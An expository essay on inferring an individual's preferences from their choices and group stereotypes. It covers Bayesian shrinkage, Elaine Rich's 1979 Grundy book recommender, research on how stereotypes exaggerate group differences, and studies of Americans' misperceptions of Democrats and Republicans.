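# Inferring One Person's Preferences from Their Choices and from Group Stereotypes

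## How a few choices and a group average combine into one estimate

Preference inference uses evidence about a person to estimate what they want. Shops do it when they decide which coupon to print for a customer, and relatives do it when they speak for patients who cannot speak for themselves. The evidence usually comes from a few observed choices and from beliefs about what similar people tend to prefer.

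A host is deciding how spicy to make dinner for a guest. The one time they ate out together, the guest ordered something mild. The host also believes that people from the guest's country like spicy food. These two pieces of evidence conflict, but the host has to choose one amount of chili.

A *preference* is how much a person likes each of the options. For spice, it is one number the host cannot see, the heat the guest likes best, from 0 (none) to 10. An *observed choice* is an option somebody saw the guest take from a set; a comparison or a rating also counts. A *stereotype* is a belief, accurate or not, about what members of a group tend to prefer. The host's *prior* is the set of probabilities the host gives to the guest's possible preferences before seeing any of the guest's choices. A *choice model* is an assumption about how preferences, beliefs and errors produce choices, for example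 that people usually, though not always, order what they like best. The *posterior* is the set of probabilities the host gives to those possible preferences after taking the choices into account.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the piece of probability theory that turns a prior into a posterior. In words, the probability of a preference after a choice is proportional to two things multiplied together: the probability that the host gave to that preference beforehand, and the chance that a person with that preference would make that choice. In symbols, for a preference u and an observed choice c:

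P(u | c) = P(c | u) × P(u) / P(c)

Here P(u) is the prior, P(c | u) comes from the choice model, and P(u | c) is the posterior. The term P(c), the overall chance of seeing that choice, only rescales the posterior probabilities so they add up to one.

Suppose every guest likes either hot food or mild food, and the host thinks 80% of this guest's compatriots like it hot. The host expects someone who likes hot food to order the mild dish 20% of the time, and someone who likes mild food to order it 90% of the time. The guest orders mild. Multiplying each group's share by its chance of ordering mild gives 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for hot and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for mild, so the probability that this guest likes hot food drops from 80% to 47%. A second mild order lowers it to about 16%.

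How much a choice reveals depends on what else was on offer. Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2008), in *A rational model of preference learning and choice prediction by children*, combined Bayes' rule with a common choice model, the Luce-Shepard rule. Under that rule, the chance of taking option i is exp(u_i) divided by the sum of exp(u_j) over all the options, where u_i is how much the person likes option i. People therefore take better-liked options more often, but never with certainty. They applied this model to an experiment by Kushnir and colleagues in which three- and four-year-olds watched a puppet named Squirrel take five red discs out of a box of toys. The box held only red discs for one group of children, half red discs for a second and 18% red discs for a third. Each child then twice picked a toy to give to Squirrel. On average, the children gave him a red disc 0.96 times out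 of two when the box held only discs, 1.29 times when half the toys were discs and 1.67 times when 18% were.

Squirrel took five red discs in a row in all three conditions. When the box held mostly blue flowers, his choices were hard to explain unless he liked red discs, but when it held only red discs, they were no evidence either way. The predictions of Lucas and colleagues' model correlated with the children's choices at 0.93, a close fit, though to a small set of averages. The model's main error was to underestimate how much the children favoured the disc when the box held only discs. The fit improved when the researchers changed the choice model to assume that Squirrel could also have chosen some other toy from outside the box, which made the same five discs more informative about his preferences.

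### The weighted average

On a scale from 0 to 10 there are many possible preferences instead of two. If preferences within the group follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, and so does the noise in each choice, Bayes' rule reduces to a weighted average:

estimate = w × (average of the person's observed choices) + (1 − w) × (group mean)

w = n·T / (n·T + S)

Here n is the number of observed choices, T is the variance between people in the group, and S is the noise variance of one choice, which measures how far a choice tends to be from what the person likes. Statisticians call the pull towards the group mean *shrinkage*. It is strong when choices are few or noisy, or when the members of the group are much alike.

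The formula has long been used outside dining. Morris (1983), in *Parametric Empirical Bayes Inference*, reviewed its use for insurance rates, false fire alarms in New York and incomes in small American districts. Hull and Kolesár (2026), in *Shrink Responsibly*, apply it to schools, where the noisy observation is an estimate of how much one school raises its pupils' test scores. They explain that the weighted average has the smallest expected squared error of any estimate when the normal assumptions hold. When those assumptions fail, it still has the smallest expected squared error among estimates that add a constant to a fixed share of the observation, as long as the means and variances are right.

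Dividing the top and bottom of w by T gives n / (n + S/T), so the group mean counts for as much as S/T observed choices.

In the dinner example, the host puts the group mean at 7 and sets T = 4, which means that about two-thirds of the group like a heat between 5 and 9. One person's orders vary about as much as preferences vary across the group, so S = 4 as well. The guest's orders average 2. With one order, w is 4/8 and the estimate is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 7 = 4.5. With four orders, w is 16/20 and the estimate is 3.0. Because S/T is 1, the group mean has the same weight as one order.

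A second host assumes the same group mean but thinks people from that country are nearly all alike, with T = 0.25, so that two-thirds of them lie within half a point of 7. This host's estimate is 6.7 after one mild order and 6.0 after four. It reaches 4.5 only after sixteen, because S/T is 16 for this host. Both hosts saw the same orders, so their estimates differ because they disagree about how much people in the group vary.

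### Three sources of error

Both hosts could also be mistaken in other ways. Suppose the guest's true liking is 2, and the real group mean is 5 with T = 4. The table gives the estimate under correct assumptions and three kinds of mistake.

| Orders seen | All assumptions right | Group mean wrong (7 for 5) | Group mean wrong and spread too small (T = 0.25) | Choice model wrong (each order reads one point high) |
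|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| 16 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.0 |

A **wrong group mean** matters most when there are few orders to correct it. In this case it makes the estimate two points too high before the first order, one point too high after it, 0.4 after four and about 0.1 after sixteen. Such mistakes are easy to make. The review *Chili pepper preference development and its impact on dietary intake* includes a study by Berry and Simons that found almost identical scores for liking chili among South Asian Indians and white Americans. The study had only 59 participants and took place in the United States, so it is weak evidence about diners in India, but it would still give an American host a reason to hesitate before doubling the chili for an Indian colleague.

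A **group spread set too small** slows the correction of everything else and makes the host overconfident. The posterior variance, 1 / (1/T + n/S), depends only on T, S and the number of choices n, not on whether those choices fitted the prior. After one order, the host with T = 4 has an estimate of 4.5 with a standard deviation of 1.4. The host with T = 0.25 has an estimate of 6.7 with a standard deviation of 0.5. This second host is much more confident, even though the guest's true liking of 2 is further from the estimate, at almost ten standard deviations away.

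Even an accurate group average can mislead about one person. In *Differences in taste perception and spicy preference*, Trachootham and colleagues compared Thai and Japanese participants and found that the Thais liked spicy food more, as most people would expect. Over 90% of the Japanese liked their food mild or without spice. But only 10% of the Thais were strong lovers of spice, and 70% were mild or moderate ones. A host who therefore served every Thai guest the hottest curry would misjudge about nine in ten of them. Uçuk and Spence (2026) conclude in their literature review, *Spicy Personality*, that tolerance for heat differs between countries but also depends markedly on personality, particularly on how much a person seeks out strong sensations.

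A host who has fed many people can estimate the spread, T, instead of guessing it. The variance of their orders includes both real differences between people and noise, so Hull and Kolesár subtract the noise variance to get T. If a hundred guests from the same country order once each, their orders have a variance of 8 and S is known to be 4, then T is about 4. Rossi and Allenby (2003), in *Bayesian Statistics and Marketing*, recommend estimating the amount of shrinkage from the data in this way, and hierarchical models do so by design because they estimate the individuals and the population together. Even one guest's orders can suggest that the assumed T is wrong. If T is 0.25, four orders that average 2 are about 4.5 standard deviations from what the host should expect. This should make the host doubt the 0.25, but the formula with T fixed still shrinks the estimate by the same proportion.

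Rossi and Allenby also warn about the shape of the prior. A normal distribution has thin tails, so using one means assuming that people far from the mean are very rare, and it pulls their estimates a long way towards the centre. It also has a single peak. If a group consists of chili lovers and chili avoiders with hardly anyone in between, pulling estimates towards the middle can hide the two camps. Their remedy is a mixture of several normal distributions, which can have more than one peak and fatter tails.

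A **wrong choice model** is a different problem, because more observations do not correct it. Suppose the guest orders one notch hotter than he likes in order to seem adventurous, and the host takes the orders at face value. The orders average 3, so the host's estimate ends up at 3, whether after a hundred orders or a thousand. The error grows from half a point after one order to 0.8 after four and nearly a full point after sixteen, because weight moves from the prior, which was right, to the orders, which the host misreads. The posterior also narrows around the wrong number. The host would need another kind of evidence, such as a half-finished plate, to discover the problem.

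The host can also misread a choice by being wrong about what the guest could have chosen. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper notices only the more expensive of two packs of peanuts and buys it. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging and higher prices. *Human irrationality* (2021) used simulations to compare the effect of such mistakes with the effect of irrationality itself. The simulated people departed from rational choice in several ways, and the robot inferred their preferences using either the correct model of the departure or a standard model of noisy but rational choice for everybody. The loss from using the wrong model was much larger than the differences between kinds of irrationality. Inferring preferences therefore requires separate choice models for people who do not know their options or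 who choose inconsistently.

### Population priors and group priors

So far the host has used a *group prior*, drawn from people who share a label with the guest. The alternative is a *population prior*, drawn from people in general, whatever their labels. The arithmetic is the same for both. Morris's formula shrinks individual estimates towards either the overall mean or a prediction from known characteristics. In one of his examples, census officials needed the average income of very small districts, where few people had been sampled. The statisticians Fay and Herriot shrank each district's estimate towards a prediction from its housing values and tax returns. In marketing, Rossi and Allenby describe the same step for households. Demographics shift the mean of the prior, and the variance around that mean covers what demographics do not explain.

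A correct group label improves the estimate a lot when nothing else is known about a person, but adds little after a few choices. Suppose the host's figure of 7 is right after all, and a second group of equal size has a mean of 3. T is 4 within each group. The population then has a mean of 5 and a variance of 8, half from differences between the groups and half from differences within them. Before any choice is observed, knowing a person's group cuts the average squared error from 8 to 4. After one choice, it cuts the error from about 2.7 to 2.0, and after four, from about 0.89 to 0.80.

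Systems that infer preferences usually have little data about each person. Rossi and Allenby note that records of household purchases rarely contain more than 20 observations per household in a product category. Many households never buy some of the products, and for these households the prior largely determines the estimate. The group label therefore has the most influence when a person has made too few recorded choices to show whether it fits them.

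Even when using the group mean lowers the average error, it makes the estimate worse for some members. The guest with a liking of 2 belongs to the group whose mean is 7. After one order at 2, the group prior gives 4.5 and the population prior gives 3.0, so the correct label makes this guest's estimate worse. Hull and Kolesár show that shrinking toward the group mean, compared with ignoring it, raises the expected squared error for anyone more than √(2 + S/(n·T)) standard deviations from that mean. With one order and T equal to S, the threshold is 1.73 standard deviations, and about one in twelve members of a normally distributed group are beyond it. The guest is 2.5 standard deviations from the mean, and his expected squared error is 7.25 with the group mean and 4 without it. For the group as a whole, shrinkage halves the average squared error from 4 to 2.

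Being accurate on average can conflict with avoiding a large error about one person, and better arithmetic will not remove that conflict. A supermarket that prints a million coupons can reasonably care about the average. A host with one guest may care more about not getting that person badly wrong, and the guest may care about this most of all if he is used to people assuming things about him.

### Why best estimates vary less than people

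Shrinkage makes the members of a group look more alike than they are. If the host makes a best estimate for every member, the estimates have a variance of w·T, which is always less than the true variance, T. With one order each and the numbers above, the standard deviation is 2 for the members' true likings, 2.8 for their raw orders and 1.4 for the host's best estimates. Hull and Kolesár find the same pattern among elementary schools in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina. The raw estimates of school quality had a standard deviation of 0.121, in units of the spread of pupils' scores. They estimated the true figure at 0.109, and the shrunken estimates had a standard deviation of 0.097. The right figure for how much the schools differ is 0.109, because it is an estimate of the spread itself.

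Giving the observations a weight of √w instead of w makes the estimates vary as much as the people do, but it also makes them a little less accurate. In the one-order case, the average squared error rises from 2.0 to about 2.3.

With no orders, w is zero. A forecaster who knows only the group label and wants the smallest squared error must then give the same answer for every member, here 7, because nothing distinguishes one member from another. Drawing each person's answer at random from the group's distribution would look more respectful of variety, but it would double the average squared error from 4 to 8. Identical answers are therefore poor evidence that a forecaster thinks the group is uniform. The forecasters with T = 4 and T = 0.25 both answer 7. To tell them apart, one has to ask each how likely a member is to like a heat of 3 or less, or see how much each one's answer changes after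 the first mild order.

### Learning human values from behaviour

Researchers who want AI systems to act on what people value face the host's problem on a larger scale. They cannot write down everything a person cares about, so many try to infer it from behaviour. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) puts this inference at the centre of value alignment, the effort to match an AI system's objectives to what people want. The unknown is a reward function, a numerical score for how good each action is in each situation, and the choice model describes how people act on their rewards. That model will never be perfect, so the paper examines how much its errors matter.

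The first result is that when actions vary continuously, for any set of observed actions there is a possible human whose behaviour differs arbitrarily little from the assumed model but whose true rewards are very far from the inferred ones. The proof changes the person's behaviour at exactly the observed actions, which is unlikely to happen in practice. The second result is more hopeful. If the probabilities of actions change smoothly enough with the rewards, the expected squared error in the inferred rewards is at most a constant times the error in the human model, so a better model gives a tighter guarantee. The technical condition is strong log-concavity, and the paper gives a simple navigation problem that violates it.

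Hong and colleagues' guarantee limits the squared error to 2S times the model's error, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For the guest who orders one notch too hot, a one-point shift with S = 4, the divergence is 1/8 and 2S is 8, so the limit is 1. This equals the square of the one-point mistake that the host never gets rid of. The number of observed choices does not appear in the limit.

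They also leave out the prior and estimate rewards from behaviour alone, which is reasonable with plenty of demonstrations from one person. A system that has only three or four of its user's choices needs a prior, and that prior can have the wrong mean or too narrow a spread.

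## Grundy, a 1979 book recommender built on stereotypes

A system with a new user has no choices to learn from, so its first guess comes entirely from the prior. *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (1979), by the computer scientist Elaine Rich, describes an early program with this problem. Rich built Grundy to recommend novels the way a librarian does for a stranger. A librarian can see a visitor's age, sex and manner before asking anything, but Grundy could not see its users, so it asked for their names and a few words describing themselves.

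### Stereotypes, triggers and ratings

A stereotype in Grundy is a list of traits that tend to occur together. Each entry gives an attribute, a value (usually from −5 to 5) and a confidence rating from 0 to 1000. The stereotype SPORTS-PERSON includes these entries:

| Attribute | Value | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Likes thrills | 5 | 700 |
| Tolerates violence | 4 | 600 |
| Likes romance | −5 | 500 |
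| Education | −2 | 500 |
| Admires physical strength | 4 | 900 |

The rating is a rough probability that someone who fits the stereotype has the trait, so a sports fan has about even odds of strongly disliking romance. Rich (1983) explains in *Users are individuals* that she based the first stereotypes on her intuitions about people and the books they read, without collecting any data.

A *trigger* links something the user types to a stereotype, and it has its own rating. The first name John activates the stereotype MAN. A user who does not watch television activates NON-TV-PERSON, which suggests somebody educated and serious. That trigger has a rating of 800 instead of 1000 because, as Rich notes, the person might be unable to afford a set. Stereotypes can also activate each other. SCIENTIST activates EDUCATED-PERSON with a rating of 900. The resulting confidence represents the probability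 that both steps are right, so 80% confidence in SCIENTIST should give about 72% confidence in EDUCATED-PERSON.

The stereotypes form a hierarchy with ANY-PERSON at the top. ANY-PERSON applies to every user and has middling values with very low ratings, about 100, so almost any other information overrides it. It is Grundy's population prior, and the stereotypes below it are group priors. It also sets a cautious default for what a user will tolerate, to avoid offending users about whom Grundy has no information. RELIGIOUS-PERSON is below ANY-PERSON, and CHRISTIAN and JEW are below RELIGIOUS-PERSON. Activating a stereotype also activates everything above it, but the more specific stereotype overrides the more general one where they differ. For example, RELIGIOUS-PERSON predicts piety, but JEW predicts much less of it.

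Most users fit several stereotypes, and these often conflict. For traits on a numerical scale, Grundy takes an average weighted by the ratings. Suppose a user calls herself athletic and intellectual. SPORTS-PERSON gives her a 5 for thrills with a rating of 700. If INTELLECTUAL gives her −4 with a rating of 800, the average is (5 × 700 − 4 × 800) / 1500 = 0.2. Grundy lowers the rating of the result to reflect the conflict. She may love thrillers or hate them, but her profile now describes a reader who hardly cares, much as a single-peaked prior misrepresents a group split into two camps. The weights also come from ratings that were guesses, whereas the shrinkage formula calculates its weights from counts and variances.

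When stereotypes agree, Grundy raises its confidence rating. FEMINIST predicts liberal politics with a rating of 700, and in a sample profile that also includes INTELLECTUAL, the rating rises to 910. Treating a second 700 as independent evidence gives the same figure, since 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91. But two stereotypes based on the same few words from the same person are hardly independent.

### What Grundy made of John Greene

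Rich reproduces a conversation between Grundy and a user named John Greene. His first name activated the MAN stereotype, which attributed to him a high tolerance for violence and suffering, a taste for suspense and fast plots, and a dislike of romance. Grundy then prompted him for words that described him. It did not recognise three of his first seven, "unconventional", "open" and "direct", so it let him add more, and he typed "relaxed jewish friendly playful thoughtful eccentric". From "jewish", Grundy inferred that he was politically liberal and interested in religion.

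To choose a book, Grundy randomly picks one trait with a high rating and a value far from the middle. It looks up the books that suit this trait and compares each with the whole profile. For John, it picked liberal politics and chose *Earth Angels* by Susan Cahill, a novel about a girl who goes to Catholic schools, enters a convent and leaves a few days before her final vows. John had not read it. Grundy described the book using the features it predicted he would like, including its liberal politics and the relationship of man to God, and John said it did not sound good.

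A librarian would have asked John why, but Grundy could not have processed an answer like the one in Rich's example, where a reader dislikes a book because the main character reminds her of her dentist. Instead, the program went through its own reasons for choosing the book, starting with the least certain. John said that the depth of the characters, the amount of romance and the politics were not the problem. He then confirmed that he was uninterested in the relationship of man to God. The program corrected his profile and ended the questions there, because Rich wanted as few of them as possible.

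One answer from John corrected Grundy's guess about religion. Grundy kept its guess about politics, although John had said only that the book's politics did not bother him, which a conservative might also say of a liberal novel. Grundy then used the word "eccentric" to suggest *Zen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, which John had already read and liked. He then agreed that Thomas Pynchon's *The Crying of Lot 49* sounded good.

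Rich recommends prioritising direct answers over inferences from behaviour, and those inferences over stereotypes. This order is sensible, but direct answers also have problems. People do not want to answer many questions before they get a book, and what they say about themselves is unreliable. Rich cites experiments in which people asked to describe themselves tended to mention whatever set them apart from the group they were in, so John might not have typed "jewish" if everyone around him had been Jewish.

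### How Grundy revised its stereotypes

Grundy also used what it learned about each user to revise its stereotypes for later users. John's lack of interest in religion could mean that the stereotype was wrong, that the trigger was wrong (because "jewish" can refer to an ethnic group), or that both were right and John was an exception. Grundy had no way to distinguish these cases, so it lowered the ratings of every stereotype and trigger involved. Rich expected the ratings of the correct ones to recover when other users confirmed them.

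The value of a trait changes by a fixed rule:

new value = (K × old value + value suggested by this user) / (K + 1)

K is a constant. If K is 9, each user moves the stereotype's values a tenth of the way towards their own. If the stereotype's value for fast plots is 5 and a man's is 1, he lowers the stereotype's value to 4.6. After twenty such men, it is about 1.5.

Rich saw that this rule ignores how much evidence supports the old value. Ideally, the first few users would change a stereotype a lot and later ones would change it less. But with K at 9, each user moves the value by a tenth of the difference, whether it is an untested guess or 999 people have already helped to set it. Keeping a count for every prediction would have solved this, but she thought it would take too much storage. She also considered using the rating in place of the count, but a trait with more evidence can have a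 lower rating. For example, plenty of evidence might show that exactly half of a group has one trait, while thin evidence suggests that 80% have another.

Ratings change by a different rule. Grundy divides the rating of the new information by the old rating, then adds the result to the old rating if the two pieces of information agree and subtracts it if they conflict. Contrary information rated 900 therefore lowers a rating of 100 by 9, but a rating of 900 by only 1. It would take about 340 such contradictions to halve a rating of 900. Grundy could correct the values in its stereotypes fairly quickly, but its confidence in a highly rated entry would stay high long after users had begun to contradict it.

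The MAN stereotype changed most visibly. Rich had written it for all adult male Americans, and it predicted a taste for suspense and very fast plots. The men who used Grundy were university teachers and graduate students, who also liked philosophical novels and literary classics, and the values for suspense and fast plots fell considerably. Rich took this as a sign that the learning worked and that the same program could adapt to different communities. The change made MAN more accurate for the men who were using Grundy. But the revised stereotype attributed to men in general a taste that probably came from working at a university, and it would have made Grundy's predictions less accurate for a plumber, for example. Grundy used most of its 90 stereotypes far less often than MAN, so after about twenty users they still consisted largely of Rich's first guesses.

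### The test with 23 users

Rich observed 23 people using Grundy. At the end of each conversation, the program also suggested some random books as a comparison. Users said that 102 of the 141 books chosen with the user model sounded good (72%), compared with 54 of the 114 random books (47%). If the user model had made no difference and all 255 answers were independent, a gap this large would occur about once in 20,000 tries. The answers came from only 23 people, so they were not independent, but the gap is still unlikely to be luck.

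The cause of the difference is less clear. Grundy described the books it chose by the features it expected the user to like, and the random books by random features, so more appealing descriptions may account for part of the difference. The random books also always came last, and users judged only a short description, which is easier to like than a whole novel.

The test also cannot show how much the stereotypes contributed, because Rich never tested them apart from the users' descriptions of themselves. Someone who types "intellectual" has nearly asked for serious literature. Guessing from the name John that a person dislikes romance is much riskier, and the 72% combines both kinds of inference with whatever Grundy learned from the answers to its questions. Running the program without the MAN and WOMAN stereotypes would have separated some of these effects. Rich could also have compared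 Grundy's recommendations with offering everyone the same few books that academics tend to like. The users were so similar that a good population prior might have done nearly as well as 90 stereotypes.

Grundy predicted that ten users would be interested in the conflict between art and science, and nine of them were. The tenth fitted three stereotypes that predicted the interest (SCIENTIST, ARTIST and CONTEMPLATIVE) but said he was definitely not interested. Rich presents him as a reminder that a stereotype expresses only a tendency. The nine correct predictions are weak evidence for the stereotypes because we don't know how many of the other users shared the interest, and at a university, most of them may have.

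Few researchers followed her in testing whether user models helped. Kobsa (1993) found hardly any other tests from the 1980s when he surveyed the field in *User Modeling*. He also mentions an experiment in which Allen asked people to predict which newspaper articles others would find interesting. The results made Allen doubt that people could predict such preferences, let alone computers.

### How a first guess limits later evidence

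Rich noticed that Grundy's early inferences had more influence than later ones, even though no rule favoured them. The early inferences tended to determine which questions Grundy asked and what it observed next, so a false stereotype can persist.

Suppose that John loves love stories, but Grundy gave him a low score for romance before he had typed a word about himself. Love stories lose points whenever Grundy compares books with his profile, so it offers him other books, and he likes some of them. Unless he types a word that happens to activate a more romantic stereotype, he has little chance to show that the score is wrong. The mistake about religion was much easier to find, because Grundy predicted that he would like religious themes and offered him a book with plenty of them, which he turned down. A recommender that works this way tends to test its wrong assumptions about what someone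 likes more often than its wrong assumptions about what they dislike.

User feedback can even reinforce the error. When a user has already read and liked a suggested book, Grundy draws conclusions from all of the book's characteristics. If the book contains little romance, Grundy takes the user's approval as evidence that he prefers little romance, which confirms MAN and raises its rating for the next male user. This is like concluding that Squirrel loves red discs because he took five from a box that held only red discs.

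Psychologists have found the same pattern in how people judge each other. *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* argues that bad first impressions last longer than good ones because people avoid those they dislike, and so learn nothing more about them. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes*, showed that false beliefs about groups can arise this way even without an initial stereotype. In their simulations, an agent spent 40 rounds choosing which of four groups to ask for help, and members of every group helped 90% of the time. The agent initially expected each group to help half the time. One success raised its estimate for that group to 67% and a second to 75%, making it more likely to ask that group again. It learned little about the other groups and continued to underrate them. Agents that chose groups at random formed more accurate estimates, and agents that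 began with a bias towards one group settled on it sooner. Two online experiments with 2,404 adults reproduced the main result.

Rich hoped that computers would revise their stereotypes more readily than people do, because computers have no emotional attachment to them. The agents in Bai and colleagues' simulations had no such attachment either, and they updated their estimates by Bayes' rule, but they still went wrong because of what they chose to observe.

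People can also keep a stereotype despite seeing evidence against it. In *Transmission of societal stereotypes to individual-level prejudice through instrumental learning*, Schultner, Stillerman and colleagues (2024) described one group to participants as wealthy, safe and educated and another as poor, uneducated and high in crime. Over 160 rounds, participants chose between one player from each group and saw whether the chosen player shared points. They knew that exactly one of the two would share, so they could infer what the other player did. The groups shared equally often, yet participants continued to favour the group described positively. The model that best fitted their choices combined different starting expectations with different learning rates for the two groups, whereas Grundy applied the same update rule to everyone.

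A recommender can avoid being limited by its first guesses about a user if it sometimes ignores them. Rich's test included random books only as a comparison, but they were also the suggestions most likely to uncover a wrong assumption, and users thought almost half of them sounded good. If one in ten of Grundy's suggestions had been random, its success rate would have fallen only from 72% to about 70%. That small loss is worthwhile for a program that its users return to, but someone who wants a single book gains nothing from the added randomness.

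Another remedy is to let people inspect and correct their profiles. Kobsa reports that researchers were increasingly doing this because stereotypes are so prone to error. One experimental system, UM, treated the profile as the user's property, even though some users might sabotage it. Grundy already stored the reasons for each entry. If it had shown them to John, he could have seen that his low score for romance came from MAN and deleted it without waiting for Grundy to suggest a love story. Kobsa doubted that this would work for larger systems, whose profiles would contain many trivial assumptions that are hard to put into plain English.

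## What Americans believe Democrats and Republicans are like

Elaine Rich wrote Grundy's first stereotypes from intuition. Such intuitions can be predictably wrong, because the traits that set a group apart come to mind more easily than the traits that are common in it. Only about 17% of Floridians are 65 or older, and the largest age bracket there is 19 to 44, as in the whole country, yet many people picture a Florida resident as a pensioner. *Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2016) uses this example to introduce a mathematical model of how people exaggerate differences between groups, and tests the model on Americans' beliefs about liberals and conservatives, for whom surveys record both what they want and what others think they want.

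### Distinctive traits and common traits

The model uses an idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who called a trait *representative* of a group if it is much more common there than in a comparison group. Bordalo and colleagues measure this with a ratio:

representativeness of trait t for group G = P(t | G) / P(t | comparison group)

The higher the ratio, the more easily the trait comes to mind, and the more people overestimate how common it is.

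Suppose 60% of people in a harbour town like vanilla ice cream best, 30% like chocolate and 10% like liquorice. In a nearby hill town, 60% like vanilla best, 38% like chocolate and 2% like liquorice. Dividing the harbour town's share by the hill town's gives a ratio of 1 for vanilla, 0.79 for chocolate and 5 for liquorice. Liquorice has the highest ratio, so it becomes the harbour town's stereotype, even though 90% of people there prefer another flavour.

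One version of the model multiplies each true share by its ratio raised to the power θ, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. When θ is 0, beliefs are accurate. The table shows what an outsider would believe about the harbour town at two higher values of θ.

| Favourite | Harbour town | Hill town | Ratio | Belief if θ = 1 | Belief if θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 60% | 60% | 1.00 | 45% | 18% |
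| Liquorice | 10% | 2% | 5.00 | 37% | 76% |
| Chocolate | 30% | 38% | 0.79 | 18% | 6% |

When θ is 1, the outsider overestimates the demand for liquorice nearly fourfold but would still offer a visitor from the harbour town vanilla, the best single guess. Once θ is above about 1.1, the outsider expects liquorice to be more popular than vanilla and offers it instead, which is wrong for nine visitors in ten.

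The stereotype also depends on the comparison group. If the outsider compared the harbour town with a place where 30% preferred vanilla, 10% liquorice and 60% chocolate, vanilla would have the highest ratio. The stereotype would then be right about the town's favourite, though still exaggerated. Bordalo and colleagues prove that if two groups rank the options in the same order of popularity, then for at least one group the most distinctive option is not the most popular. Stereotypes are therefore especially misleading about groups that are much alike. They are more accurate when the groups differ in what most members are like, as with the belief that Swedes are blond.

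For preferences on a scale, the same weighting pushes the believed group means apart. If two groups have normal distributions with the same spread, each believed mean moves away from the other group by θ times the real gap. Suppose one group likes a chili heat of 6 on average and the other likes 5. If θ is 1, a host believes the averages are 7 and 4, which is three times the real gap. In another version of the model, people forget the least distinctive types and often underestimate the group's spread as well, which would give the host a wrong mean and too much confidence in it.

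Bordalo and colleagues tested the role of the comparison group with cartoons. All participants saw the same 25 girls, 13 in purple T-shirts and 12 in green, next to 25 boys, for 15 seconds. For some participants, the boys wore the same mix of colours as the girls. For others, the boys wore purple and blue, so only girls wore green and only boys wore blue, which made each group's minority colour distinctive. When the minority colour was distinctive, 46% of participants thought it was the group's most common colour, compared with 35% when it was not. The effect is modest, and across all versions of the experiment, the results went in the predicted direction in eight of eleven samples.

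### Beliefs about political positions

Bordalo and colleagues studied beliefs about real groups using two existing survey datasets. In the first, 1,174 liberals and 500 conservatives answered questions about 45 moral issues, either for themselves or as they thought a typical liberal or conservative would. The second came from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters, and covered ten political issues in various years between 1964 and 2012. Counting each issue in each year separately gave 111 comparisons. In 109 of them, people believed the gap between the two sides was larger than it was, by an average of 0.62 points on six- or seven-point scales.

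The exaggeration was greatest where a group's distinctive answers were far from its common ones. Conservatives' most common response to the statement that it can never be right to kill a human being was strong disagreement, which was also their most distinctive response. People's beliefs about the conservative average on this question were off by only 0.09 positions. Another question asked how relevant it is to moral judgments whether someone cared for a weak or vulnerable person. The answers that most distinguished conservatives from liberals were "slightly relevant" and "not relevant at all", but these were not conservatives' most common answers. People underestimated the importance conservatives gave to such care by 1.06 positions.

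Beliefs about one side also depended on the other side's real views. Among issues on which conservatives had the same average view, people placed conservatives 0.58 positions further right for every position that liberals were further left. The model predicts this if people remember how conservatives differ from liberals, but it is hard to explain if they only remember what conservatives think.

In the election survey, people estimated where each *party* stands, but their estimates were compared with the real averages for ordinary liberals and conservatives. Someone who thinks politicians are further apart than their voters could answer accurately and still appear to exaggerate. This mismatch cannot be the whole explanation, because people exaggerated slightly more in the moral survey, where the questions were about a typical liberal or conservative.

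### Beliefs about who supports each party

People also have exaggerated beliefs about who the parties' supporters are. In *The Parties in our Heads*, Ahler and Sood (2017) asked 1,000 Americans in March 2015 to estimate what percentage of each party's supporters belonged to each of four groups associated with that party. They compared the average answers with figures from large surveys.

| Group | Believed share | Actual share |
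|---|---|---|
| **Democrats** | | |
| Black | 41.9% | 23.9% |
| Union members | 39.3% | 10.5% |
| Gay, lesbian or bisexual | 31.7% | 6.3% |
| Atheist or agnostic | 28.7% | 8.7% |
| **Republicans** | | |
| Evangelical | 41.6% | 34.3% |
| Southern | 40.4% | 35.7% |
| 65 or older | 39.1% | 21.3% |
| Earning over $250,000 a year | 38.2% | 2.2% |

Party supporters were wrong about their own side too. Republicans thought that a third of Republicans earned over $250,000, and Democrats thought 44% did. For every group except the high earners, people who followed political news most closely gave the most exaggerated answers. Media coverage might explain this, but Ahler and Sood did not test whether it does.

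The believed shares are all between 29% and 42%, while the real ones range from 2% to 36%. People might have answered "about a third" whenever they did not know, but that would not explain why participants in a smaller experiment underestimated groups that do not fit a party's image. They thought that 19% of Republicans earned under $50,000 (actually 41%) and that 12% were non-Christian or had no religion (actually 19%). Guessing a third would have led them to overestimate the second group.

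Ahler and Sood used the same experiment to test three other explanations, with just under 100 people in each condition. Paying people for accuracy did not improve their estimates, which suggests they were not exaggerating to express their feelings about a party. Making the shares of all the groups in a category add up to 100% reduced the typical error of 23 points by only about two points. Telling people how common each group was in the whole population did not help either. Their estimates went up, perhaps partly because they answered with a slider instead of typing a number.

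### What happened when people learned the real shares

In two more experiments, Ahler and Sood told some participants the real shares for the party they opposed. Others only estimated the shares, and a control group did neither until later. At the end of the second experiment, the informed participants estimated the shares again, and their average error had dropped from 27.7 points to 6.1.

Their beliefs about what the other party's supporters *wanted* changed less. In the first experiment, participants placed the typical supporter on four policy scales with deliberately extreme ends, such as a national maximum income enforced by a 100% tax. The control group chose the extreme end associated with the party 35% of the time, compared with 29% for those who knew the real shares. Informed participants also felt 6.4 points warmer towards the other party than the control group on a 101-point scale,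 but only 1.5 points warmer than people who had estimated the shares without learning them, a difference that could be due to chance. In the second experiment, learning the shares reduced people's discomfort with having the other party's supporters as neighbours, colleagues or in-laws by 2.5 points out of 100.

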